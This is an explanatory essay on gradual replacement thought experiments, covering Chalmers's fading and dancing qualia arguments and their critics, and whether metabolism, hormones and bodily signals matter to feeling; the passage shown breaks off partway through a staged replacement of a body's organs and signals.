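# Gradual replacement arguments about metabolism and feeling

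## Feeling, metabolism and the claim that only living things feel

Gradual replacement arguments are thought experiments in which someone replaces the parts of a conscious being, one at a time, with parts of another material that do the same work. The question is whether the being's experience would survive. In the best-known version, silicon devices replace neurons, and its defenders conclude that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. But several theories trace the simplest kinds of experience to the rest of the body: its organs and hormones, its signals to the brain, and the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. Whether the argument also works for these depends on what they contribute to feeling.

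Feeling, or affect, is conscious experience that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as pain, hunger, fear or ease. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, which much of this literature uses, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Presumably a rabbit that goes without food feels something and a car that runs out of petrol doesn't, even though a light comes on in its dashboard.

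### From low blood glucose to feeling shaky

Metabolism is the set of chemical processes by which an organism takes in energy and matter and uses them to build and repair itself. Glucose is one of its main fuels in humans. According to *Glucose as fuel for HPA axis regulation*, the brain accounts for around 20 per cent of the body's energy use at rest, relies almost exclusively on glucose and can store very little of it. Blood glucose therefore has to stay within a certain range. Keeping a vital quantity within the range needed for survival is called homeostasis.

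Much of this regulation depends on hormones, which are chemicals that glands release into the blood and that alter what cells elsewhere do. *Challenges in Modelling Hypoglycaemia-Associated Autonomic Failure* describes what happens in people without diabetes as glucose falls. Below 4.5 millimoles per litre, the pancreas releases less insulin, the hormone that helps tissues take glucose out of the blood. Below 3.8, it releases glucagon, which mainly makes the liver break down its stores and produce new glucose. The adrenal glands also release adrenaline, which raises glucose production further and limits how much glucose other tissues take.

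All of this can happen without the person feeling anything. Symptoms start at slightly lower blood glucose levels. The systematic review *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia* found a median threshold of 3.4 millimoles per litre in people without diabetes and 3.0 in people with type 1 diabetes. *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* lists the early warnings as sweating, palpitations, trembling and hunger. Their function is to get the person to eat. The stress response that releases adrenaline also makes the heart pound and the hands tremble, and the person feels shaky because the brain registers changes like these.

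Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition through nerves and through chemicals in the blood. Singer and Damasio (2025) describe both channels in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with most of the internal organs, and its receptors respond to stretch, temperature and chemicals such as glucose. A few brain regions lack the barrier that separates the rest of the brain from the blood, so hormones and toxins reach them directly.

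*Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* lists confusion, slurred speech and poor concentration separately from shaking and sweating, because they come from the brain running short of glucose. The systematic review found no difference between the glucose thresholds of the two groups of symptoms, so a person may well be shaky and confused at once. This differs from the usual account, in which the brain symptoms appear later, as glucose falls further.

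### What metabolism might be to feeling

Metabolism could matter to that shaky feeling in three ways. First, it could be a power supply. Neurons need energy to work, and when glucose runs very low, a person loses consciousness. If metabolism contributes only energy, any other source of energy would serve as well.

Metabolism could also be a source of signals. The brain gets information about the body's condition from the glucose level and from the adrenaline released when glucose drops. A battery could not replace metabolism in this role, because it would not send the brain any signals about the liver. But a device that sent the brain the same signals at the same moments might be able to, even if nothing inside it was metabolising.

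Or metabolism could be part of what feeling is. On this view, there can be no feeling without the living process, roughly as there can be no digestion without food, so a device that sent perfect signals without metabolism would not produce feeling.

A person can run short of glucose without feeling the usual warning symptoms. *Pancreas-Brain Crosstalk* describes diabetic patients who, after repeated episodes of low glucose, stop recognising the symptoms, mainly because their sympathetic nervous system (the branch that drives the stress response) reacts less strongly. This particular feeling therefore follows the body's warning signals more closely than its fuel supply. This does not show whether metabolism is part of feeling, because these patients' cells keep metabolising throughout.

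In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses that metabolism takes place in water and at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where water molecules strike any larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of a cell exert weaker forces than the ones that buffet them, so they work by nudging random motion in useful directions. Even the simplest known cells involve many hundreds of chemicals. Godfrey-Smith infers that life could not have arisen at the scale of familiar machines, though he leaves open whether people could later build artefacts that maintain themselves in some other way. Metabolism is quite unlike drawing fuel from a tank, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that it does more than deliver energy.

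### Functionalism and biological naturalism

Replacement arguments usually serve to defend functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it has the right functional organisation, whatever it is made of. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. For a functionalist, hunger might be whatever state arises when the body runs low on fuel, turns attention towards food, and subsides once the animal has eaten. This definition doesn't specify a material. Functional organisation includes internal processes as well as behaviour, so two animals that act alike could still differ in functional organisation.

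Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organisation is computational, so running the right program would be enough for feeling. A functionalist can reject this addition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve particular material properties, and no program performs them just by running.

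The main rival in this debate is biological naturalism, a name used for two different claims. The philosopher John Searle introduced it for the view that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of lower-level processes in the brain. Seth uses it for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth's usage is now widespread, and his claim is the one that a replacement argument threatens, since a person rebuilt from non-living parts who still felt pain would be a counterexample. Seth allows that a living thing that isn't carbon-based might be conscious.

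Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that some authors define the view as requiring only that certain biological properties be necessary for consciousness under the actual laws of nature. Someone who holds this need not show that being alive itself matters, and de Weerd observes that an artificial system might have metabolism or self-production without clearly counting as alive. Other authors define the view as a rejection of functionalism, which would exclude Godfrey-Smith, who argues within a functionalist framework that metabolism is important.

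The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* offers the most useful division of biological naturalists for replacement arguments. It sorts them by their views on "broad-brush" capacities, which are either visible to an outside observer or consist of coarse cognitive mechanisms, such as a long-term memory store. Flavor One holds that computers cannot match the broad-brush capacities that consciousness needs, because they lack something biological, perhaps a metabolism, that makes those capacities possible. Flavor Two holds that computers could match them but still lack consciousness, because consciousness also needs some fine-grained process that computers don't have. If frogs are conscious, Flavor One implies that no computer will ever do everything a frog does, while Flavor Two allows that a computer might hunt and flee like a frog and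 feel nothing.

Schwitzgebel has computers in mind, but the division applies to non-living systems in general. Flavor One predicts that a body rebuilt from non-living parts will at some point fail at something an observer could notice, while Flavor Two allows the body to lose feeling and still look normal. Schwitzgebel reads Godfrey-Smith as Flavor One, Searle as Flavor Two, and the philosopher Ned Block as exploring both.

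### Why some theorists tie feeling to staying alive

Theorists who expect feeling to depend on life start from homeostasis, but they disagree about how much of the living body feeling needs.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, sets the least demanding condition for feeling. He grants that homeostasis alone is not enough, since thermostats aren't conscious and the human body regulates its blood pressure without the person feeling it. On his account, feeling arises when automatic responses are no longer enough, and he describes consciousness as "felt uncertainty". An animal in a burning building, for example, cannot rely on its breathing reflex, because the air has changed. It has to try something new and know whether it is working before it suffocates. Drifting away from the safe range feels bad and returning to it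 feels good.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, also offer an explanation of why feelings differ in kind. An animal whose need is eight out of ten for overheating and eight out of ten for suffocation cannot combine these into a "total need" of sixteen out of twenty, because if it dealt only with the heat, it would still suffocate. It must track each need separately and decide which one comes first. They then describe a simulated agent that works this way, with three competing needs and only limited information about its simulated body and surroundings. The agent uses this information to infer which need is most pressing, and adjusts its confidence in its plan as it acts. They conclude that such an agent may plausibly feel something.

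So on this theory feeling requires a particular kind of regulation, not metabolism. Metabolism explains why animals have needs, but a program can have needs too. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would return to places where misleading signals had suggested its needs were being met, much as animals return to places where they received cocaine, but they say this behaviour would not settle whether it feels. They base their case on the mechanism, and they liken the agent's computations to the brain's "under functionalist assumptions". Anyone who doubts functionalism can accept the whole description of the agent and still doubt that it feels.

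The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his co-authors argue that feeling requires both a nervous system and a living body. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) treats consciousness as a means for a living organism to experience what is going on inside its body. Bacteria and plants metabolise and regulate themselves, but on this account they feel nothing, because without a nervous system they cannot form maps or images of their own state. A nervous system alone is not enough either, because feeling comes from interoceptive nerves working together with the living interior they serve.

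Singer and Damasio describe an anatomical basis for the partnership between the nervous system and the body. Around 80 per cent of the fibres in a mammal's vagus nerve lack myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates faster nerves, which leaves them open to chemicals from surrounding tissue. They write that neural and bodily signals "comingle" along the way. A review of Damasio's book *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes him as calling feelings "at once mental and physical".

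This makes the living interior a requirement, and therefore metabolism at least a source of signals. The talk of mixing suggests a stronger claim, that the body's chemistry is an ingredient of the feeling. But when Singer and Damasio explain what current AI lacks, they point mostly to slow, continuous, graded signalling, and they mention new hardware that imitates some of it. Their account leaves open what would happen if an artificial interior supplied all of those signals.

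Seth goes furthest, starting from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. In these theories, perception is the brain's current best estimate of what is causing the input. Seth applies this to interoception, where predictions about the heart or the blood serve mainly to control the body and only secondarily to find out about it. A predicted value works as a target, and the body acts to meet it. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad while sights have shapes and locations.

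Seth's argument up to this point requires only regulation, and Solms could agree with nearly all of it. Seth then argues that the need to stay alive does not stop at any particular level of the body, because each neuron also keeps itself intact. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, a cell continually makes its own parts and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. This self-production is called autopoiesis.

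To connect the cell with the predicting brain, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that persist hold themselves together. Such a thing must avoid states that would be very improbable for the kind of thing it is. It cannot measure that improbability directly, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, F, which is never smaller than the improbability of its sensory signals s under its own model:

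F ≥ −ln p(s)

Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth suggests that the free energy a cell minimises in its metabolism is in some physical sense the same as that minimised by a brain in perception, though he grants that this equivalence is much disputed. If they are the same, the process behind conscious experience extends to the chemistry by which cells produce themselves.

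Seth's claims about how consciousness depends on life vary in strength. The most cautious is that human experience makes sense only in light of our being alive, which implies nothing about machines. A "weak" biological naturalism says that consciousness needs a functional organisation that only living things can achieve. The "strong" version, which he is drawn to, says that consciousness depends on living material itself, and on this version metabolism is part of what feeling is. He stays neutral on whether a finer-grained functional description could capture what is special about that material.

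Solms and colleagues argue that the grounds Seth gives, including self-production (autopoiesis), are all functions that do not depend on a particular substrate, so an engineer could in principle build them. They also cite Seth's remark that robots might have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis. But in the same sentence Seth does not attribute self-production to those robots, and self-production is what separates the strong version of his view from a theory of regulation.

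In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but rejects prediction as its basis because, he argues, animals act to get things done, whether or not their actions make the world less surprising. He had already identified another starting point in bodily feelings such as thirst and shortness of breath, which register important metabolic conditions and which he thinks may be the most basic states that feel like anything.

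Suppose someone feels shaky from low blood glucose, and a surgeon with unlimited skill gradually replaces the parts that produce this feeling: the pancreas, the adrenal glands, the vagus nerve, and finally the chemistry inside each cell. Each new part is non-living and does the same work as the part it replaces. Would the person still feel shaky?

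## How the neuron replacement argument works

Philosophers developed the replacement argument for the brain, not for the pancreas or the adrenal glands. David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) gives the best-known version. The idea is older and at first concerned meaning rather than experience.

### Earlier versions

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* appeared in a journal in 1980 with replies from other researchers. Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding, because understanding depends on the "causal powers" of the brain. He compared the mind to lactation, since everyone accepts that only certain materials can produce milk.

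In *The 'causal power' of machines*, one of the replies to Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells, each programmed to turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, the person would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and took it as a reason to doubt Searle. He also rejected the comparison between meaning and lactation, because milk is a substance defined by its chemistry, whereas nobody thinks meaning is a substance the brain secretes. A similar disagreement arises when feeling is compared with metabolism, because metabolism is certainly chemical and feeling may or may not be.

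The philosopher John Haugeland commented on Searle's article in the same issue, and Seth cites his commentary as another source of the thought experiment. *Minds and Material Composition* (Blackmon, 2010) traces the later discussion through Savitt in 1982 and Cuda in 1985 to Chalmers. Cuda called his paper *Against neural chauvinism*, where "chauvinism" means the belief that only neurons can support a mind.

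In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a surgeon who secretly replaces the left half of someone's visual cortex overnight with a gadget of wires and transistors. That half handles the right side of the visual field. The gadget affects the rest of the brain exactly as the missing tissue would have, so the next day the person has to speak, act and think as though both sides of a page look alike. Zuboff thinks it absurd to suppose that the right side might still look different. He concludes that we can know without any experiment that the gadget preserves experience.

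Chalmers accepts that there may be no contradiction in the idea of experience changing while everything else stays the same. He claims only that such a change is very implausible under the actual laws of nature.

### What functional organisation specifies

The argument depends on what stays the same during the replacement, so Chalmers defines functional organisation with some care. To describe a system's functional organisation, one lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the dependencies between them. The dependencies determine how each component's next state follows from the earlier states of all the components and from the inputs, and how the outputs follow from the components' states. Chalmers puts this in words, but for n components with states s₁ to sₙ and an input x, it amounts to one rule for each component:

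sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

A similar rule covers the outputs, and none of these rules specifies a material. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a chip can both have a sensor that is either cold or warm, a switch that is either on or off, and a rule that turns the switch on after the sensor has been cold. At that level of description, they have the same functional organisation.

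The level of detail, or grain, matters because the same brain has many functional organisations. Treating it as just two components, the left and right hemispheres, would leave out nearly everything it does. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. At that level, the chemistry inside a neuron matters only so far as it affects what the neuron does to the rest of the system.

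Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at that level of detail and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin might count as an isomorph of someone who is awake. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as that system.

### From the first chip to Robot

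Chalmers defends the principle by first supposing that it is false, so that a conscious person could have a silicon isomorph, called Robot, with no experience at all. Philosophers call this a case of absent qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the pain of a headache. Chalmers then describes a series of small steps that lead from the person to Robot.

In the first step, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. The chip has to communicate with living neighbours, so it comes with tiny transducers that convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes a response, and other devices convert that response into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. The neighbouring neurons therefore behave just as they would if the original neuron were still there.

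Next, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeon removes the converters between them. As the silicon region grows, it involves biochemistry only at its edges, where chips meet neurons. By the end, chips have replaced every neuron and the system is a copy of Robot. If other brain cells matter, such as the glial cells that surround and support neurons, Chalmers counts them as components and replaces them too.

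Throughout the series, the brain stays connected to a body, which supplies inputs and carries out movements. Chalmers does not replace the body piece by piece, and his example does not depend on what the body's organs are made of.

### Fading qualia and the case of Joe

The person at the start of the series has rich experience and Robot is assumed to have none, so experience must end somewhere in between. It could disappear suddenly or fade gradually.

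If experience disappeared suddenly during the replacement, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience. A surgeon could then switch that field off and on by swapping the neuron and its chip. If the surgeon replaced the neuron in smaller steps, replacing just a few molecules could eliminate the field. Chalmers argues that any cut-off, such as 25 or 50 per cent, would be arbitrary, and that the laws linking matter to experience would contain a sharp break unlike anything in the known fundamental laws. A very steep decline would not count as sudden, because experience would still pass through the levels in between. Chalmers admits that nobody can disprove a sudden disappearance, but he considers it very unlikely.

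If experience faded instead, someone about halfway along would have experience that was much weaker but not gone. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. The original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and has only the mildest twinge. But he is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms, may well complain about the noise, and reports a throbbing headache.

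Joe is sincerely wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and paying closer attention would not correct him. He isn't lying or pretending, because his functional organisation leaves no more room for pretence than the original person's did. Chalmers finds this implausible because, in familiar cases, conscious beings who are rational and attentive can judge their experience fairly well. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but so does their functioning, and a drowsy person doesn't normally insist on being wide awake. Some blind patients do believe they can see, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's is not.

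The argument depends on Joe because Robot is a less troubling case. If Robot has no experience, its claims about its headache are false, but in a sense nobody is there to be mistaken. Joe is conscious, and he is mistaken about what he is feeling at that moment.

### The argument in numbered premises

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. In both premises "possible" means possible under the actual laws of nature. A longer version shows more of what the argument assumes:

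1. Suppose that a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person has no experience.
2. For each neuron, a silicon part could do everything relevant that the neuron does, so a series of small swaps could lead from the person to the isomorph without changing the functional organisation. (The duplicate premise.)
3. Experience would not vanish all at once when a surgeon swapped one small part. (The continuity premise.)
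4. So somewhere in the series there would be a subject whose experience had faded a great deal but not disappeared, and who still judged it to be as rich as ever.
5. This subject would be rational and attentive, because their functional organisation would be the same as the original person's.
6. A rational, attentive subject could not be badly wrong about their own experience. (The noticing premise.)
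7. So there could be no such subject, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

The reasoning is Chalmers's, though the names of the premises are not. Someone who believes that Robot would feel nothing has to reject at least one step. They might doubt that silicon could do a neuron's work, that experience would fade rather than stop, or that people would notice it fading. They might also challenge step 5, which assumes that judging and paying attention depend only on functional organisation.

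Chalmers says the argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not conclusively prove it. An opponent can accept that Joe is possible, but then has to accept that consciousness and thought can fail to match on a large scale.

Chalmers's reasoning also applies to replacements other than silicon. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, each doing a single neuron's work. They could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person did everything. If the functional organisation survived, even as a pattern of causes and effects among marks on paper, the same argument gives reason to think that the whole system would have the original person's headache, though the one remaining worker would not feel it. Chalmers accepts this, but others may find it harder to believe than Joe, and could reasonably take it as grounds for doubting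 one of the premises.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not show that Robot's experiences would be the same as the person's. Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The systems in between might then see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about their experience, because they would experience a difference between two colours wherever they reported one. Chalmers therefore offers a further argument.

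Suppose again that the person sees red and the silicon isomorph sees blue, and that the brain is replaced in steps of 10 per cent. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So the experiences at two neighbouring stages, at least once in the series, must differ enough for a person who had both to notice, even though at most a tenth of the brain is different.

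Chalmers then puts both versions of that tenth into one head. The person keeps the neural circuit and receives the silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that controls which one acts on the rest of the brain. Both circuits can receive inputs the whole time, so each is in the right state when the switch selects it.

Suppose the person is looking at a red apple when someone flips the switch. On this assumption, the apple now looks blue. But the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the person doesn't flinch, remark on the change or form any new judgement about it. If the switch is flipped back and forth many times, the colours "dance" between red and blue, and the person doesn't notice even when watching closely.

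The same set-up works against absent qualia. If experience faded over the series, a switch between two stages could make a headache go from throbbing to mild and back while the person complained of it in the same way. Chalmers considers this harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is immediate and happens to a single subject. The argument also relies less on the continuity premise, since a sudden jump would only make the difference between neighbouring stages larger. But if experience jumped from full to none, there would be no conscious subject to notice its absence while the silicon circuit was in control.

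Ten per cent is an arbitrary figure, but the fraction cannot be too large. If the switch replaced half the brain, it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument also does not rule out very small differences between isomorphs, such as two nearly identical shades of dark red, because nobody would expect the person to notice them. Chalmers adds that colour experience may depend mostly on one small area of the brain, in which case a single swap could produce the whole change from red to blue.

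Chalmers also points out that someone could in principle carry out the experiment, but that the result is predictable. The person would report seeing the same red throughout, since the same organisation produces the same reports. Chalmers thinks this report would be hard to dismiss, though he agrees it would not be proof. Sceptics have good reason to be unimpressed, because they would predict the same report.

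Another of Chalmers's arguments bears more directly on metabolism. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functional organisation stays much the same. If experience depended on details below the level of function, people's experiences might already be changing back and forth without their knowing it. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when changes within neurons do not. A biological naturalist could answer that metabolism continues while individual molecules come and go, but would end if an ordinary chip replaced the neuron.

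### Why neither argument is a sorites

The replacement argument can look like a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so it seems that a single grain must be a heap too. Seth describes the replacement argument in similar terms, asking why replacing a hundred brain cells, or all of them, should make a difference to consciousness if replacing one does not.

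The essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* objects that Chalmers never assumes this. In the fading argument, he allows each chip to weaken experience a little but rejects the result halfway along, where a rational person is badly wrong about their own pain. By contrast, there is nothing strange about a half-sized pile of sand being a borderline heap.

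The dancing argument starts with a large difference between the two ends of the series, and the conclusion is that some part of that difference must be noticeable. It doesn't add up small differences either, unlike a sorites, where the premise is that each small step is harmless and the conclusion is that all of them together are harmless.

Zuboff comes closer to a sorites when he extends his conclusion from one piece of the brain to the next until gadgets have replaced the whole brain. But he first argues that each replacement leaves experience exactly the same, and no number of zero differences can add up to a large one. His argument can therefore fail only if there is a flaw in what he says about the single replacement.

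The essay also points out that Chalmers's fading qualia argument compares different systems at different points in the series, while his dancing qualia argument compares one subject before and after a switch. An objection about people failing to notice changes therefore applies to the dancing qualia argument but not to Joe's case, because his experience doesn't have to change during the game.

### Searle's patient who cannot cry out

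Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) describes three possible outcomes of replacing a brain with silicon chips. In the first, the chips have the same power to cause consciousness as the brain, so the person's mental life and behaviour both continue. In the second, the chips copy only the brain's inputs and outputs, so behaviour continues but consciousness disappears. In the third, the person remains conscious but becomes paralysed and can no longer show it. Searle points out that some patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are fully conscious but unable to move.

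Searle concludes that behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness. He does not rule out conscious silicon, since silicon is conscious in the first outcome.

Only the outcome in which behaviour continues without consciousness conflicts with Chalmers. Searle describes it from the point of view of a patient whose conscious experience shrinks as the chips go in. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice say, beyond their control, "I see a red object in front of me."

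Unlike Joe, who is wrong about his experience, Searle's patient knows exactly what is happening but cannot tell anyone. If such a patient were possible, experience could fade without anybody being mistaken about it, and the noticing premise would not help Chalmers.

Chalmers replies that an unchanged organisation cannot account for these new beliefs. The patient's horror and the thought "I'm going totally blind" must correspond to something in the brain, unless beliefs can exist independently of it. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the replacement, which was to help support the thought that this was a nice basketball game. The chips are an unlikely source too, since Searle presumably isn't suggesting that they produce the new beliefs. The case of the paralysed patient does not count against organisational invariance, because a replacement that stops the person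 moving has not preserved the organisation.

The reply seems right about the patient as Searle describes them. It is less decisive against someone who thinks that genuine judgements, like experiences, depend on what the brain is made of. On that view, Joe wouldn't really judge that he has a throbbing headache. He would only be in a state that produces the same words and actions as that judgement. This rejects step 5 and avoids saying that Joe is mistaken. But it has an almost equally strange consequence, which is that Joe is conscious but can never act on any true thought about how mild his headache is.

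### Organisational invariance and substrate flexibility

Even if every step of the argument succeeds, its conclusion can be read in two ways. The first reading, organisational invariance, is that if a functional isomorph existed, it would have the same experiences as the original. This does not specify which materials can have the required organisation. The second, substrate flexibility, is that conscious states can occur in some materials other than those of carbon-based life. This is true only if some other material can have the required organisation.

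Organisational invariance, the principle that any isomorph of a conscious person would also be conscious, could be true even if only living cells can do everything neurons do. It would then be impossible to build an isomorph from silicon. Chalmers accepts this, though he says there is little evidence that silicon could not do a neuron's work. If it couldn't, he says, silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle.

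The duplicate premise has a different role in arguments for organisational invariance and for substrate flexibility. A defender of organisational invariance can assume an isomorph and ask whether it is conscious, though the intermediate systems in the series must also be possible. Chalmers doesn't think that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chips, would make much difference. He argues that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for systems that a surgeon could convert into one another step by step. A defender of substrate flexibility can't assume an isomorph, and must show that some material outside carbon-based life can do what neurons do.

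*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* criticises Seth for presenting the argument as a defence of substrate flexibility when Chalmers was defending organisational invariance. The essay grants that substrate flexibility bears more directly on whether machines could be conscious. But some objections Seth reports, including ones based on Godfrey-Smith's work, count only against substrate flexibility.

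Substrate flexibility could also be true even if organisational invariance is false. A silicon being might have different experiences from its human isomorph, or it might be conscious for reasons unrelated to its functional organisation.

A "weak" biological naturalist, in Seth's sense, can therefore accept organisational invariance but deny that anything non-living could be an isomorph of a conscious person. Substrate flexibility doesn't by itself refute biological naturalism, since Seth doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon.

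## Extending the replacement to organs, hormones, bodily signals and cell metabolism

Chalmers's series ends with a silicon brain in an unaltered body. A longer series is needed to ask whether someone would still feel shaky without a living pancreas, adrenal glands or metabolising cells. Published work seldom sets one out in full, so the five stages below are a reconstruction. They start from a remark by Chalmers and draw on work about the related question of what a brain would need to keep working without its body.

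### From glial cells to metabolism

Chalmers allows that glial cells may matter, in which case the surgeon replaces them like any other component. By his standard, a description of the system must include whatever affects behaviour. Adrenaline can make people's hands tremble, and low glucose can make them slur their words. Hormones and metabolism therefore belong in the description for the same reason as glial cells.

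But the description represents each component only by its states and its effects on other components. It treats metabolism as whatever raises and lowers glucose and keeps neurons firing, and leaves out the chemistry that does this. A functionalist thinks that nothing important is missing. A biological naturalist who takes metabolism to be part of feeling will object that the description includes only metabolism's effects and omits metabolism itself.

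It is also unclear which components would have to be replaced. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, defend the "enactive" view that consciousness is a process by which a whole organism regulates its life. They ask what the vat would have to contain to duplicate a person's experience. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also need glial cells and immune cells, which help to mediate mood, emotion and pain. Hormones might be part of what produces consciousness or only background conditions. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that nobody knows, and conclude that philosophers who imagine a brain in a vat don't know what they are supposed to be imagining.

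This is less of a problem for a replacement argument, because its defender can add every doubtful item to the list of things to replace. But the duplicate premise then has to hold for far more than neurons.

### A model of brain and body

A simple model, also a reconstruction, helps to keep track of what each replacement preserves. Let N be the state of the brain and B the state of the body's chemistry. Let S stand for what the senses deliver, and E for the food and air the person takes in. Then:

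N(t + 1) = f(N(t), B(t), S(t))

B(t + 1) = g(N(t), B(t), E(t))

The first equation contains B because the body's chemistry affects the brain. The brain also affects the body's chemistry, so the second equation contains N, and the two have to be solved together. Thompson and Cosmelli reach the same view by considering the engineering, and argue that a brain and whatever keeps it alive have to regulate each other.

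Suppose Ruth, who doesn't have diabetes, receives an infusion of insulin that lowers her blood glucose from 5 to 3 millimoles per litre. Below 3.8 her body releases glucagon and adrenaline. At around 3.4 she starts to feel shaky, and by 3 her heart is pounding and she is hungry and afraid. So far B has been changing N. N then changes B, as her fear triggers the release of more adrenaline. She also goes looking for something sweet, which will change E.

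Her brain doesn't respond to everything in B. It responds to certain effects, such as impulses in the vagus nerve and hormones that reach it through the blood. If h(B) stands for these signals, the first equation becomes:

N(t + 1) = f(N(t), h(B(t)), S(t))

Now suppose a surgeon replaces the body's chemistry with a device. The device has its own internal states, D, and sends the brain signals k(D). If k(D) equals h(B) at every moment, the brain's next state will be the same as it would have been with the original body. The same reasoning applies to every later state. This is a signal-preserving replacement, which keeps a part's effects on other parts but not the chemistry that produced them.

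The signals have to match whatever Ruth does and eats, so a recording would not be enough. If the device replayed the signals from an afternoon when she sat still, they would be wrong as soon as she ran for a bus. Thompson and Cosmelli stress that most of the brain's inputs are consequences of its own activity. They add that an exact match is probably impossible in a world with random noise. A defender of the argument could reply that the match need not be exact, as long as the errors are no larger than the normal day-to-day variation in Ruth's own body.

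The model treats f and g as fixed rules and leaves out how the body maintains the cells that carry them out, which matters to Seth's view in particular. In a living body, these cells wear out unless metabolism rebuilds them. The body's chemistry therefore both sets the next level of glucose and maintains the liver and pancreas that regulate it. In a process-preserving replacement, the new part has the same effects on other parts and also continues to produce itself, whether in the same chemistry or another.

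A donor kidney is a process-preserving replacement, because its cells continue to make and repair their own parts. A dialysis machine that affected the rest of the body exactly as a kidney does would still not be one, because technicians have to maintain it. In the series that follows, the surgeon uses only signal-preserving replacements. If metabolism matters to feeling only as a source of power and signals, Ruth should feel the same at the end.

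### Organs and glands

The surgeon starts with the organs that supply and clean the blood, including the heart, lungs, gut, liver and kidneys. Their substitutes have to deliver oxygen and glucose, remove waste, and keep the blood's salts and proteins within range. A pump that ran at a steady rate would fail because, as Thompson and Cosmelli point out, blood flow increases in whichever part of the brain becomes more active. The substitutes must respond to these local needs from moment to moment, without anyone outside working out what the needs are.

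To preserve Ruth's fear, the artificial liver also has to store glucose and release it when glucagon arrives, and the artificial heart has to beat harder in response to adrenaline, or she won't feel it pound. If all this works, the first stage removes a large amount of self-producing tissue but changes nothing that reaches her brain.

She never felt most of what that tissue did. The philosopher Matthias Michel makes a similar point in a reply to Seth, which *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes. People digest food and fight infections without experiencing it, and they keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Michel concludes that there is no reason to link consciousness to self-production and some reason not to. His examples show that self-production is not enough for feeling, but Seth never claimed it was, and the examples don't show whether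 feeling is possible without it.

In the second stage, sensors and pumps replace the glands. The device is a more complete version of the insulin pumps that some people with diabetes wear. When Ruth's glucose falls below 3.8, the device releases glucagon and adrenaline from cartridges, in the amounts her pancreas and adrenal glands would have released. It must also connect to the nerves that used to control the adrenal glands, because Ruth should get a burst of adrenaline when a car swerves towards her, whatever her glucose level.

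The adrenaline is the same molecule as before and has the same effects. Only the living gland that made it is missing. Few people would expect Ruth to be less afraid because her adrenaline came from a factory.

### The signals that report the body's state

The third stage replaces the signals themselves. Electrodes give the brainstem the impulses that the vagus nerve would have delivered, and other devices reproduce the effects that hormones in the blood would have had on the brain. The substitutes have to match the original signals fibre by fibre, including slow and graded changes, and still depend on what Ruth's brain does.

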